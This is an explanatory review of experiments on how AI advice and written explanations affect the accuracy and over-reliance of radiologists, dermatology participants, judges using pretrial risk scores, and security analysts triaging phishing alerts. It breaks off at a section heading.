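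At least five points of the 7.2-point advantage came from cases that GPT-4 diagnosed correctly. When it reasoned step by step, it got 16 of the 20 cases right, and radiologists followed those diagnoses at least 90.8% of the time, which gave them correct answers in at least 72.6% of all cases. With the standard answer, it got 15 cases right and radiologists followed those diagnoses at most 90.1% of the time, for correct answers in at most 67.6% of all cases.

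Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the AI's accuracy in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But when they kept only the cases where the AI did equally well in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with steps and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the steps had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the format made the most difference. Accuracy that high also suggests that the AI was right in most of the remaining cases, which would make them a poor test of whether clinicians notice its errors.

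The experiment doesn't compare reasons with no reasons either, because the standard answer often included a short explanation, although the paper describes it as a diagnosis without one. For a 59-year-old woman with a painful, long-blind eye, the standard answer cited the mass in her eye and the masses in her liver, and concluded that she had a cancer that had spread, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The 7.2 points therefore reflect both the benefit of about 189 words over about 63 and any effect of the longer prompt on GPT-4's accuracy.

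### Why the list of diagnoses did worst

Radiologists who saw the AI's list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, followed its first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when that diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising because such a list seems to offer a comparison with the alternatives, which Fok and Weld found missing from most explanations. Doctors also use these lists to avoid settling on an answer too early.

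Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers choose from it and stop thinking about what it leaves out. They cite older research in which people given a diagram of possible causes failed to notice that some were missing. The case of the woman with the painful eye shows how this could happen. She had a melanoma of the eye, but her list contained only metastatic carcinoma, three other conditions of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The comments explained why carcinoma fitted better than the other four, and a radiologist could agree with every comment and still miss the melanoma.

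The researchers also say that the list gave no explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but their example includes a reason for all five. A better explanation may be that radiologists who have read why four alternatives are less likely feel they no longer need to weigh the diagnoses themselves.

Some of the gap may also come from differences in the wrong diagnoses each group saw. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, the step-by-step answer in four and the standard answer in five, so the groups were not judging the same mistakes. "Metastatic carcinoma" is close to the truth for a melanoma that has spread, and a nearly correct diagnosis is easier to accept than an absurd one. To measure the effect of the list itself, an experiment would need to present the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats.

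### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared written reasons with other formats in people with very different amounts of training in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

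| What participants saw | Overall change in accuracy | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap added | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they simply made people follow the AI more often. Adding heatmaps to the prediction hardly changed its effect, much as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The extra harm from wrong written explanations was statistically significant, but the overall differences between formats weren't.

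The explanations tended to apply a real criterion to an ambiguous image, and rarely described a feature that wasn't there. When the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a lay reader could see it in the photograph but would lack the experience to judge whether there was enough to be suspicious. Vague or generic explanations are hard to contradict because they fit almost any mole, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found them more convincing.

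### How much the physicians had to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the format, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong.

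But wrong advice couldn't have lowered the physicians' accuracy much, because they were right only 11.5% of the time at first. Each saw about 2.5 photographs with wrong advice. If they were as accurate on these as on the others, all 153 physicians together would have diagnosed about 44 of them correctly without help, or 11 for each of the four formats. Even if wrong advice had overturned half of those diagnoses, accuracy on these photographs would have fallen by less than six points. The lay participants were right 69.7% of the time at first, so the same tendency to follow wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy far more.

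Accuracy scores would also miss much of any over-reliance on the AI. A physician who abandons one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but scores zero both times. To find out whether physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnoses.

To check whether the difficulty of the task explained the result, Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students. Students were more likely than physicians to be "deferential", which the paper defines as being right only when the AI was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from lead author Xuhai Xu's university department, presents this as evidence that clinical experience protects against deference. But the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI and was right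 11.5% of the time would miss both of two photographs with wrong advice 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. Physicians may be more resilient than students, but they would also score better on this measure just by knowing more dermatology.

The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons, though the difference could be due to chance.

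### Better-matched confidence

Written reasons may have done more to align the physicians' confidence with their accuracy than to improve their decisions. Without AI, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. When the AI was wrong, written explanations still had this benefit, whereas the other formats weakened the relationship. Among lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

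Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the language model's prose and therefore thought harder. If so, written reasons could help a doctor decide when to order another test or ask a colleague, even if the first diagnosis doesn't improve. The evidence is thin, with about 38 physicians per format. A correlation also shows only that more confident answers tend to be more accurate, so a group that was always 30 points too confident could still have a correlation of 1.

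### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, half the participants formed their own opinion before seeing the advice, and the others saw the advice from the start. Those who saw it from the start later reconsidered their answers with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential participants in most groups. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group shown written explanations.

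That result is a weak warning for clinics where the AI's answer is already on the screen. With 153 physicians split across four formats and two orders, each group had about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference also has the flaw described above. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis. Both findings could be true, since early advice can remind a doctor of a forgotten disease and also discourage them from looking further.

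### Physicians' preference for visible research

Language models can now support their reasons by searching guidelines, running clinical calculators and examining parts of an image. Yan and colleagues asked three physicians to compare the answers o3 gave with and without these tools on 315 cases. In 84% of cases, the physicians preferred the reasoning that used tools, most often because it cited literature or guidelines.

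The model was right in 34.9% of cases, or about 110. Even if the physicians preferred its reasoning in all of those, they also preferred it in at least 155 cases where its answer was wrong. Visible research evidently makes reasoning more appealing, but appealing reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the reasoning, the model had found relevant evidence but misapplied it.

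The physicians did better at judging final answers. For each case, they ranked three answers: one from o3 with tools, one from o3 without tools and one from the older GPT-4o. They ranked the answer from o3 with tools first in about 95% of the cases where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. They ranked the answer from o3 without tools first in 47% of the cases where it was right and 27% of those where it was wrong.

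Yan and colleagues describe the 24% figure as over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so a wrong answer could come first because it was the least bad. They also made no treatment decisions of their own. The rankings measure preference, and a physician might prefer one answer to the other two without being willing to act on it.

### What could account for the differences

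Experience probably explains some of the disagreement, since it seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice. The radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the standard answer or step-by-step reasons. After wrong advice without any reasons, Khanna and colleagues' students kept only 36% of their points on a drug they had correctly chosen. The measures aren't equivalent, but the difference is large. Longer or fuller reasons didn't help people reject more errors in either experiment, so it's not clear that written reasons add anything.

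The number of possible answers also affects how much harm an experiment can detect. With two options, as in the mole experiment, anyone who rejects a wrong verdict is right, so every wrong verdict accepted through over-reliance lowers accuracy. When doctors type their own diagnosis, rejecting the AI's may replace one wrong answer with another, while correct advice can supply a diagnosis they would never have recalled. Tasks with open answers therefore tend to show large benefits and small harms, even if people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

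The effect of prose style is harder to isolate, because none of these experiments varied the tone while keeping the content the same, as Marusich and colleagues did with online participants. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have produced a confident tone. The explanations in the X-ray experiment came from a model trained on radiologists' reports, with the usual expressions of doubt, and people over-relied on those too, so hedged language is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

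Whether written reasons raise people's average accuracy depends largely on how often the AI is right. Compared with a prediction alone, written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, reasons would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 58% of the time. For the students choosing drugs, the threshold would be 44%. The AI systems in these two experiments were well above these thresholds, at 83% and 73%.

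These experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the effects Khanna and colleagues measured would produce an average gain of 5.7 points instead of 3.3. The students would still lose 4.9 points on the 5% of cases the AI got wrong, and the higher average would make that loss harder for a hospital to notice.

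## Judges and other legal decision-makers

The software that advises judges is usually much simpler than the systems in the medical experiments. A judge deciding on pretrial release or a sentence may receive a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. In their evidence review, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most of these tools use older statistical methods. They found only one in use that relies on advanced machine learning.

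Nearly all the research on how judges use AI recommendations concerns predictions of behaviour rather than legal questions, such as whether a precedent applies. Predictions are easier to study because court records show whether a defendant returned to court, whereas the correctness of a legal opinion is hard to measure.

### An open score and a proprietary one

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and COMPAS are two of the best-known American tools. The PSA's formula is public and leaves out race, ethnicity and geography, according to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment: Risk Factors & Formula* (2016).

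Because PSA reports list the factors behind each score, a judge can check the score. The 21-year-old in the bail example had seven points toward his new arrest score, three of them for a pending charge. If a court had dismissed that charge before his arrest but its database was out of date, the judge could see that those three points were wrong. If the charge was still pending, the judge could ask what it was, because the PSA adds the same points for a minor charge as for a serious one.

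COMPAS gives a judge much less to check. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works. Researchers who tried to reconstruct the formula found something close to a weighted sum, so COMPAS seems to be opaque mainly because of secrecy, not complexity. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an appeal from a defendant who objected that he couldn't review the basis for his COMPAS score (Garrett and Monahan, 2019, *Judging Risk*).

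A published formula can still be inaccurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. In pairs of defendants where one later missed court or reoffended and the other did not, the tools gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges who use the PSA or COMPAS will therefore see many misleading scores.

### The Dane County trial

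If making a score's formula public were enough to help judges use it well, the PSA should improve their decisions. Researchers tested whether it did in Dane County, Wisconsin, between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. In a randomly chosen half of first hearings, the commissioner (the judicial officer in charge) received the PSA and a recommendation based on it. The commissioner then either released the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail.

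An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a slightly updated version of the interim data, with 1,891 cases. Their counts give these rates:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
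|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The PSA hardly changed how often commissioners set cash bail, but it did influence whom they set it for. Commissioners' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 70% of the time when they didn't, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give 70% as the rate for judges who saw the PSA.

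It is hard to tell whether the changed decisions were better, because nobody can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this problem by using the random assignment. Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with the PSA and 1,000 without it, and 750 defendants in each group receive signature bonds. Of those 750, 150 miss court without the PSA and 130 miss court with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would miss court on a signature bond, so commissioners with the PSA must have set cash bail for about 20 more of them. They must also have set it for about 20 fewer people who would have appeared, because the number who appeared on a signature bond rose from 600 to 620. Errors, meaning signature bonds for people who miss court and cash bail for people who would have appeared, therefore fell by about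 40 per 1,000 cases, though their total number remains unknown.

In the real data, the PSA did not significantly change the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The results were similar when the researchers analyzed cash bail and signature bond recommendations separately, so there is no sign that the PSA helped commissioners choose which recommendations to override.

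Following the PSA in every case would probably have been worse. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners set it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that relying on the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new criminal activity, as the 21-year-old did, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it, and missed court dates and days in jail didn't change significantly.

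The researchers suspect that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, and that bail rarely deters anyone. They estimate that the bail decision affects the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect decisions would have changed crime and attendance very little. The error-rate analysis avoids this problem because it depends on how defendants would behave on a signature bond, not on whether cash bail would change their behaviour.

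No group in the trial saw the scores without the factors. The results therefore show that an open tool can fail to improve decisions, but not whether commissioners would have done worse with an opaque one.

### Why judges ignore scores or cite them selectively

In July 2020, Pennsylvania courts began using a sentencing tool with a far less informative output. As Pruss (2023) describes in *Ghosting the Machine*, the tool adds points for age, prior convictions and other facts to get a score from 0 to 18. An early version showed judges the score and how it compared with other defendants' scores. After years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias, the state's sentencing commission removed both. Judges now see "Additional Information" if the defendant's risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. The first label is a suggestion to order a report on the defendant's background,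 but it doesn't show whether the risk is low or high.

Only two of the 15 judges Pruss interviewed regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. One judge wanted to know how the tool arrived at its results ("Show me the math"), and another would have preferred to see the risk category.

Opacity was only part of the problem. Judges already had habits about when to order background reports, which can take 60 days or longer. Several didn't know where on the sentencing form the recommendation appeared, and one, who didn't believe the county used such a tool, phoned a supervisor during the interview. Adding a list of factors to the form wouldn't help judges who never look at that part of it. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but Pruss expects these volunteers were more interested in risk tools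 than most judges.

Judges who use risk scores may use them selectively. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts that each used a different tool. One judge described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In a hearing that Esthappan observed, the same judge detained a man with a low score because his gun had an extended magazine, which the tool didn't take into account.

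In the first case, the judge thought the tool gave a factor too much weight, and in the second, that it omitted an important one. Advocates of factor-based explanations hope professionals will use them this way. But the interviews can't show whether either override was correct.

Another judge said he looks for the reasons behind a high score, but goes straight to the number when he is in a hurry. He may therefore rely on the score most when he has little time to check it. Hearings in these courts typically last about five minutes.

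Judges also cite scores to defend their decisions. One told Esthappan that he sometimes points to a favourable score when he releases a defendant whom the victim wants detained. Judges fear public anger if they release a defendant who then hurts someone, but they seldom face criticism for detaining a person who would have been harmless. A judge who cites a score in court may have reached the decision without it, so agreement between the score and the decision is weak evidence that the judge relied on the score.

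### Good and bad overrides

The value of an override depends on both the tool and the judge. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when the tool recommended release, 15% of judges agreed less than 40% of the time, while 22% agreed more than 70% of the time. Judges with high agreement rates released more than three times as many defendants as those with low rates. Yet reoffending was no more common among defendants assigned to the judges with high rates, which suggests that many of the other judges' overrides were unnecessary.

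Judges often overrode these recommendations because they gave criminal history or the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. Listing the factors behind a score could encourage this. A judge who reads "prior conviction" beside the score may treat it as a further reason for caution, although the score already includes it.

In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions, so overrides often spared people unnecessary cash bail. Some judges also do better than the tool because they know more about the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which the better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although such an address predicted little about the defendants' conduct.

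At sentencing, a judge can also override a score without doubting its prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that risk scores in Virginia led to longer sentences for high-risk defendants and shorter ones for low-risk defendants, with no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. According to Pruss, following the tool would have meant longer sentences for young people, but judges systematically departed from it. A judge may accept that a 21-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still regard youth as a reason for leniency. Judges also tended to depart from the advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, which is harder to defend.

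Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Frequent overrides support the first conclusion better than the second, because a judge who overrides a quarter of all recommendations could still accept most of the wrong ones. The evidence is also limited. Their review covers mainly American research, and the Dane County trial is the first randomised field trial of its kind. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias.

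### Explanations tested on lay people

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) examined explanations of pretrial risk scores more directly, in two online experiments with lay participants. Participants predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of their release, and also made predictions about loans. The experiments presented a model's advice in several ways, almost all of which made predictions more accurate. But participants couldn't judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, didn't adjust their reliance to the model's performance, and responded to its advice in racially biased ways. According to a later summary by Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), neither explanations nor feedback improved participants' performance.

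In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim and colleagues had 559 people each rate 30 real defendants' risk of reoffending from 0 to 10. One group saw only the defendants' profiles, another also saw a model's score, and four more saw the score with an explanation. Two of the explanations ranked features by their Shapley values, showing either all of them or only the strongest in each direction. The other two gave three counterfactual versions of the defendant for whom the model would have reversed its prediction.

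The researchers measured how far the model moved each prediction:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

p is the participant's prediction, r is the model's, and b is the average prediction by people who didn't see the model. If people without the model estimate a defendant's risk at 40% on average, the model's estimate is 80% and a participant's is 60%, the influence is 0.5. This measures how much people rely on the model without requiring them to make a judgement before they see its prediction, but high influence is desirable only when the model is right.

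Shapley and counterfactual explanations helped with different goals, but neither made predictions more accurate, fair and reliable at the same time. One reason may be that every profile already listed all six features the model used, so the explanations added no new facts about the defendant, only how the model had weighed those features. Lay people have little basis for judging whether a model gives too much weight to a juvenile charge, for example.

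### Eight judges and a hypothetical defendant

Judges have more relevant experience, but they found counterfactuals confusing. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting state judges from districts that use the PSA to think aloud as they made release decisions about realistic defendants. For each defendant, a judge first decided using the charge, risk factors, scores and recommendation. The judge then saw single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise the decision.

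At first, the judges mistook these changes for new facts. One judge was shown a version of a defendant with one missed court date instead of two and said, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear." Others couldn't understand how one defendant's record could have changed in both directions. In a real hearing, a judge who made this mistake could detain someone because of a conviction that never happened.

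The judges generally ignored the changes when the researchers explained that these were hypothetical. The last four judges received more training, including examples of how to use a counterfactual, but responded in the same way.

The 21-year-old's case shows why such hypotheticals fit badly with a judge's task. At 23 he would have scored 4 instead of 5 for new arrest, but the judge has to decide about a man who is 21 and has no control over his age. Lawyers usually use hypotheticals to examine what somebody did. In a negligence case, they ask whether the victim would still have been hurt if the defendant had acted more reasonably, and the answer helps to determine who is responsible. The counterfactual about age instead describes the PSA, so to use it the judge has to briefly evaluate the formula rather than the defendant. The judge could learn from it that the score of 5 depends on a small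 difference in age, and could adjust for that difference if it seems unimportant.

One judge could imagine using counterfactuals, and would question "the underlying math" if a single change moved the recommendation by several levels. The judge might also use a counterfactual to decide which facts to ask about in court, such as the circumstances of an old missed court date.

The ordinary list of risk factors fitted the judges' reasoning better, and several said they paid more attention to it than to the scores. Another judge accepted recommendations at either extreme and went back to the individual factors only for those in between. The researchers didn't classify decisions as right or wrong, so the study can't show whether reading the factors helped judges reject bad advice.

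### Language models and legal questions

Language models can advise on legal questions as well as make predictions, and can write out their reasons. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used a simulated war crimes appeal, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a different case, taken from an experiment in which judges had paid little attention to the law. Neither GPT-5 nor those judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

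These results concern models that decide cases alone, but they suggest that if judges respond to sympathy and a model doesn't, judges may override the model's advice even when it is legally correct. Good legal reasons might persuade judges to follow the advice, or judges might still give more weight to considerations the model left out.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) raises the opposite concern. Language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the examiners found serious legal errors in convincing prose. They worried that this "deceptive fluency" could lead inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed advice. This was the examiners' opinion rather than an observation of how lawyers behaved. Newer models may also make fewer such errors.

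None of these three studies gave judges or lawyers a model's reasons and measured how they responded to wrong advice. The war crimes appeal would suit such a test because its precedents provide a standard for assessing legal advice. Researchers could show judges a persuasive argument for the wrong outcome and count how many accept it.

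## Security analysts

It is easier to test whether security analysts reject wrong advice than whether judges do. Experts can usually establish whether an email was an attack, but nobody can find out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

### Many alerts and few attacks

Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects a possible attack, such as repeated failed logins or an unusually large data transfer. The average security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks, receives 3,832 alerts a day and ignores 62% of them, according to figures cited in *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025). Junior analysts usually triage the alerts, closing those that look harmless and passing the rest to more experienced colleagues for investigation.

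A missed attack usually does far more damage than a needless investigation, so analysts should escalate many alerts that are probably harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give a formula for the lowest probability of an attack at which escalation is worthwhile:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Under Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule, an analyst should escalate an alert if its chance of being real is at least C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An analyst who sees only the verdict "not malicious" can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 15%. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule in a computer simulation, without human analysts.

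### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono randomly assigned the 167 analysts in the trial of Microsoft's phishing agent to three groups:

- 52 analysts judged emails in random order, without AI help.
- 59 analysts saw the emails that the agent considered malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.
- 56 analysts saw the emails in that same order, along with the agent's verdicts, its reasons and its stated accuracy.

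Each analyst judged 25 emails. For two of the emails, Bono had planted a wrong verdict and a false justification, so the agent appeared to have flagged a harmless email as malicious and cleared an attack.

| Email | Number per analyst | Wrong answers without AI | Wrong answers with verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly flagged | 4 | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 19 | 35% | 14% |
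| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 1 | 48% | 54% |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | 1 | 17% | 46% |

Analysts who used the agent missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without it missed 17% of the same kind of email, a statistically significant difference. Those who used the agent were not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. If everyone who would have missed the attack unaided also missed it with the agent, the agent misled about a third of those who would otherwise have caught it.

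This harm does not show in the average results. At the rates in the table, both groups would catch about four of the five attacks in a queue, but analysts with the agent would raise about three false alarms, compared with seven for analysts without it. Overall accuracy would be 83% with the agent, 68% without it, and 92% for someone who copied every one of the agent's verdicts.

Among the 20 emails the agent cleared, its help led to about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks per queue. This is a net benefit unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

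### Why analysts accepted the all-clear

The agent's stated accuracy, 95% for "not malicious" verdicts and 80% for "malicious" ones, probably explains part of the difference. An analyst who believed these figures would see a 5% chance that an email with a "not malicious" verdict was an attack. Under the trial's four-to-one scoring, calling an email malicious made sense only if that chance was above 20%, so it was reasonable to accept the verdict unless the analyst found something suspicious in the email itself.

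The same scoring gave analysts as much reason to check a malicious verdict as an all-clear. Analysts who accepted a malicious verdict without checking it would lose one point 20% of the time, and those who accepted an all-clear would lose four points 5% of the time, so the expected loss was 0.2 points either way. Analysts may have paid more attention to how often each verdict was wrong than to how many points a mistake would lose them. Pay also depended on speed, and analysts could save the most time by accepting all-clears unchecked, because each queue had 20 cleared emails and only five flagged ones.

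The reasons for an all-clear are also harder to check than the reasons for a flag, which usually include something specific to look up, such as a link to an illegitimate domain. In the paper's example of an all-clear, the agent reported no evidence of phishing and said the branding and unsubscribe options were consistent with a professional newsletter. An attacker can copy these features, and an analyst would have to search the email again to confirm that it has no evidence of phishing. The planted justifications also didn't obviously clash with the emails, so analysts were unlikely to find the errors by checking the stated reasons. The agent's real mistakes might be easier to spot.

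The order of the emails may have contributed too. Analysts with the agent's help saw the five flagged emails first and then the 20 cleared ones, so on average they had just read nine or ten harmless emails when they reached the planted attack. Analysts without help saw the emails in random order. The group that saw the sorted emails without verdicts could have shown how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report that group's results on the planted errors.

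The difference between the two kinds of error is also uncertain, because each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email and the 54% and 48% come from 56 and 52 decisions. A rough calculation gives a margin of error from 13 percentage points fewer accepted false alarms to 25 more. Bono concludes that analysts were not "rubber-stamping" malicious verdicts. They did spend longer on malicious emails with the agent's help (2.8 minutes instead of 1.9), but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial increase in accepted false alarms.

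None of the three groups saw verdicts without reasons, so the trial can't show whether the reasons reduced over-reliance, increased it or had no effect. Bono also doesn't report how many analysts opened the file containing the reasons.

### The vendor's conclusions

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The paper reports the 46% figure, but its main claim is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts review only the emails it flags. About 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent cleared, and 17% from analysts' knowledge of the agent, including its verdicts and reasons. If 20% of emails were malicious and the agent made errors at the same rate as in the trial, the figure would be 3.1.

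Bono argues that reviewing the emails the agent cleared has little benefit because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. But 54% of analysts caught the attack it had wrongly cleared, which nobody would have caught without a review. At 1.8 minutes each, reviewing the 20 cleared emails takes 36 minutes, or about 67 minutes for each additional attack caught. That time would be longer if the agent missed fewer attacks, but some companies might still think the review worthwhile.

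### Explanations in other experiments

In an earlier pilot in 2022, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, added recording software to the tools their analysts used for real security work. The analysts made little use of the explanation tools, which did not improve the accuracy of their decisions. The pilot measured behaviour, but it predates written explanations from today's language models.

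Explanations were more helpful in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023), though only when the alerts were right. Each alert predicted that an update to a software component had quietly fixed a security flaw, and participants judged whether the prediction was correct. They recognised true alerts faster and more accurately when given an explanation that described the type of flaw and its impact. On the two false alerts, they took longer to decide with an explanation and were no more accurate. The extra time suggests they were trying to make sense of explanations for flaws that didn't exist.

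*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 139 people who had cybersecurity knowledge and had to decide whether to block potentially malicious internet domains. Explanations didn't improve their performance, and they reported less trust in the AI after using it. Their comments suggest that they applied their own criteria and that seeing how the AI separated malicious domains from harmless ones made some of them doubt it. If lower trust helped them reject wrong advice, the benefit was too small to improve their overall results.

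*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Time per alert | "Trust calibration" (0 to 100) | Changed their first answer |
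|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 77.9 | 23% |

Rajhans measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire about trust in automation, so it records opinions, whereas accuracy, time and changed answers measure behaviour. A higher score means more trust, whether or not that trust is warranted.

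Every recommendation came with an explanation or a confidence score, so the closest thing to an unexplained recommendation was one with a score alone. Adding an optional rationale to the score raised participants' accuracy by 17 percentage points, a statistically significant gain and one of the better results for written reasons in this field. But Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, or how participants did when it was. If the AI was usually right, participants could have become more accurate just by following it more often. Trust and accuracy rose together across the four styles, which is consistent with that explanation.

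The changed answers are also inconclusive. Rajhans calls the 23% of changes in the best-performing group "justified", but the study's definition includes any change made after reading the explanation, even from a right answer to a wrong one.

Participants liked the counterfactuals, such as a statement that the alert would have had lower priority if the sender's internet address had not been on a list of known threats. Judges found counterfactuals about defendants confusing, but an analyst can use this one to decide to look up the address, since the list may be out of date. Sliders also let participants change some facts and see how the recommendation changed. However, the counterfactuals took the longest to use, and participants rated them the most mentally demanding.

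Many experiments in this field use stand-ins for analysts. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), for example, 12 of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the study's recommendations preliminary because of its small sample.

### Evidence from real alerts

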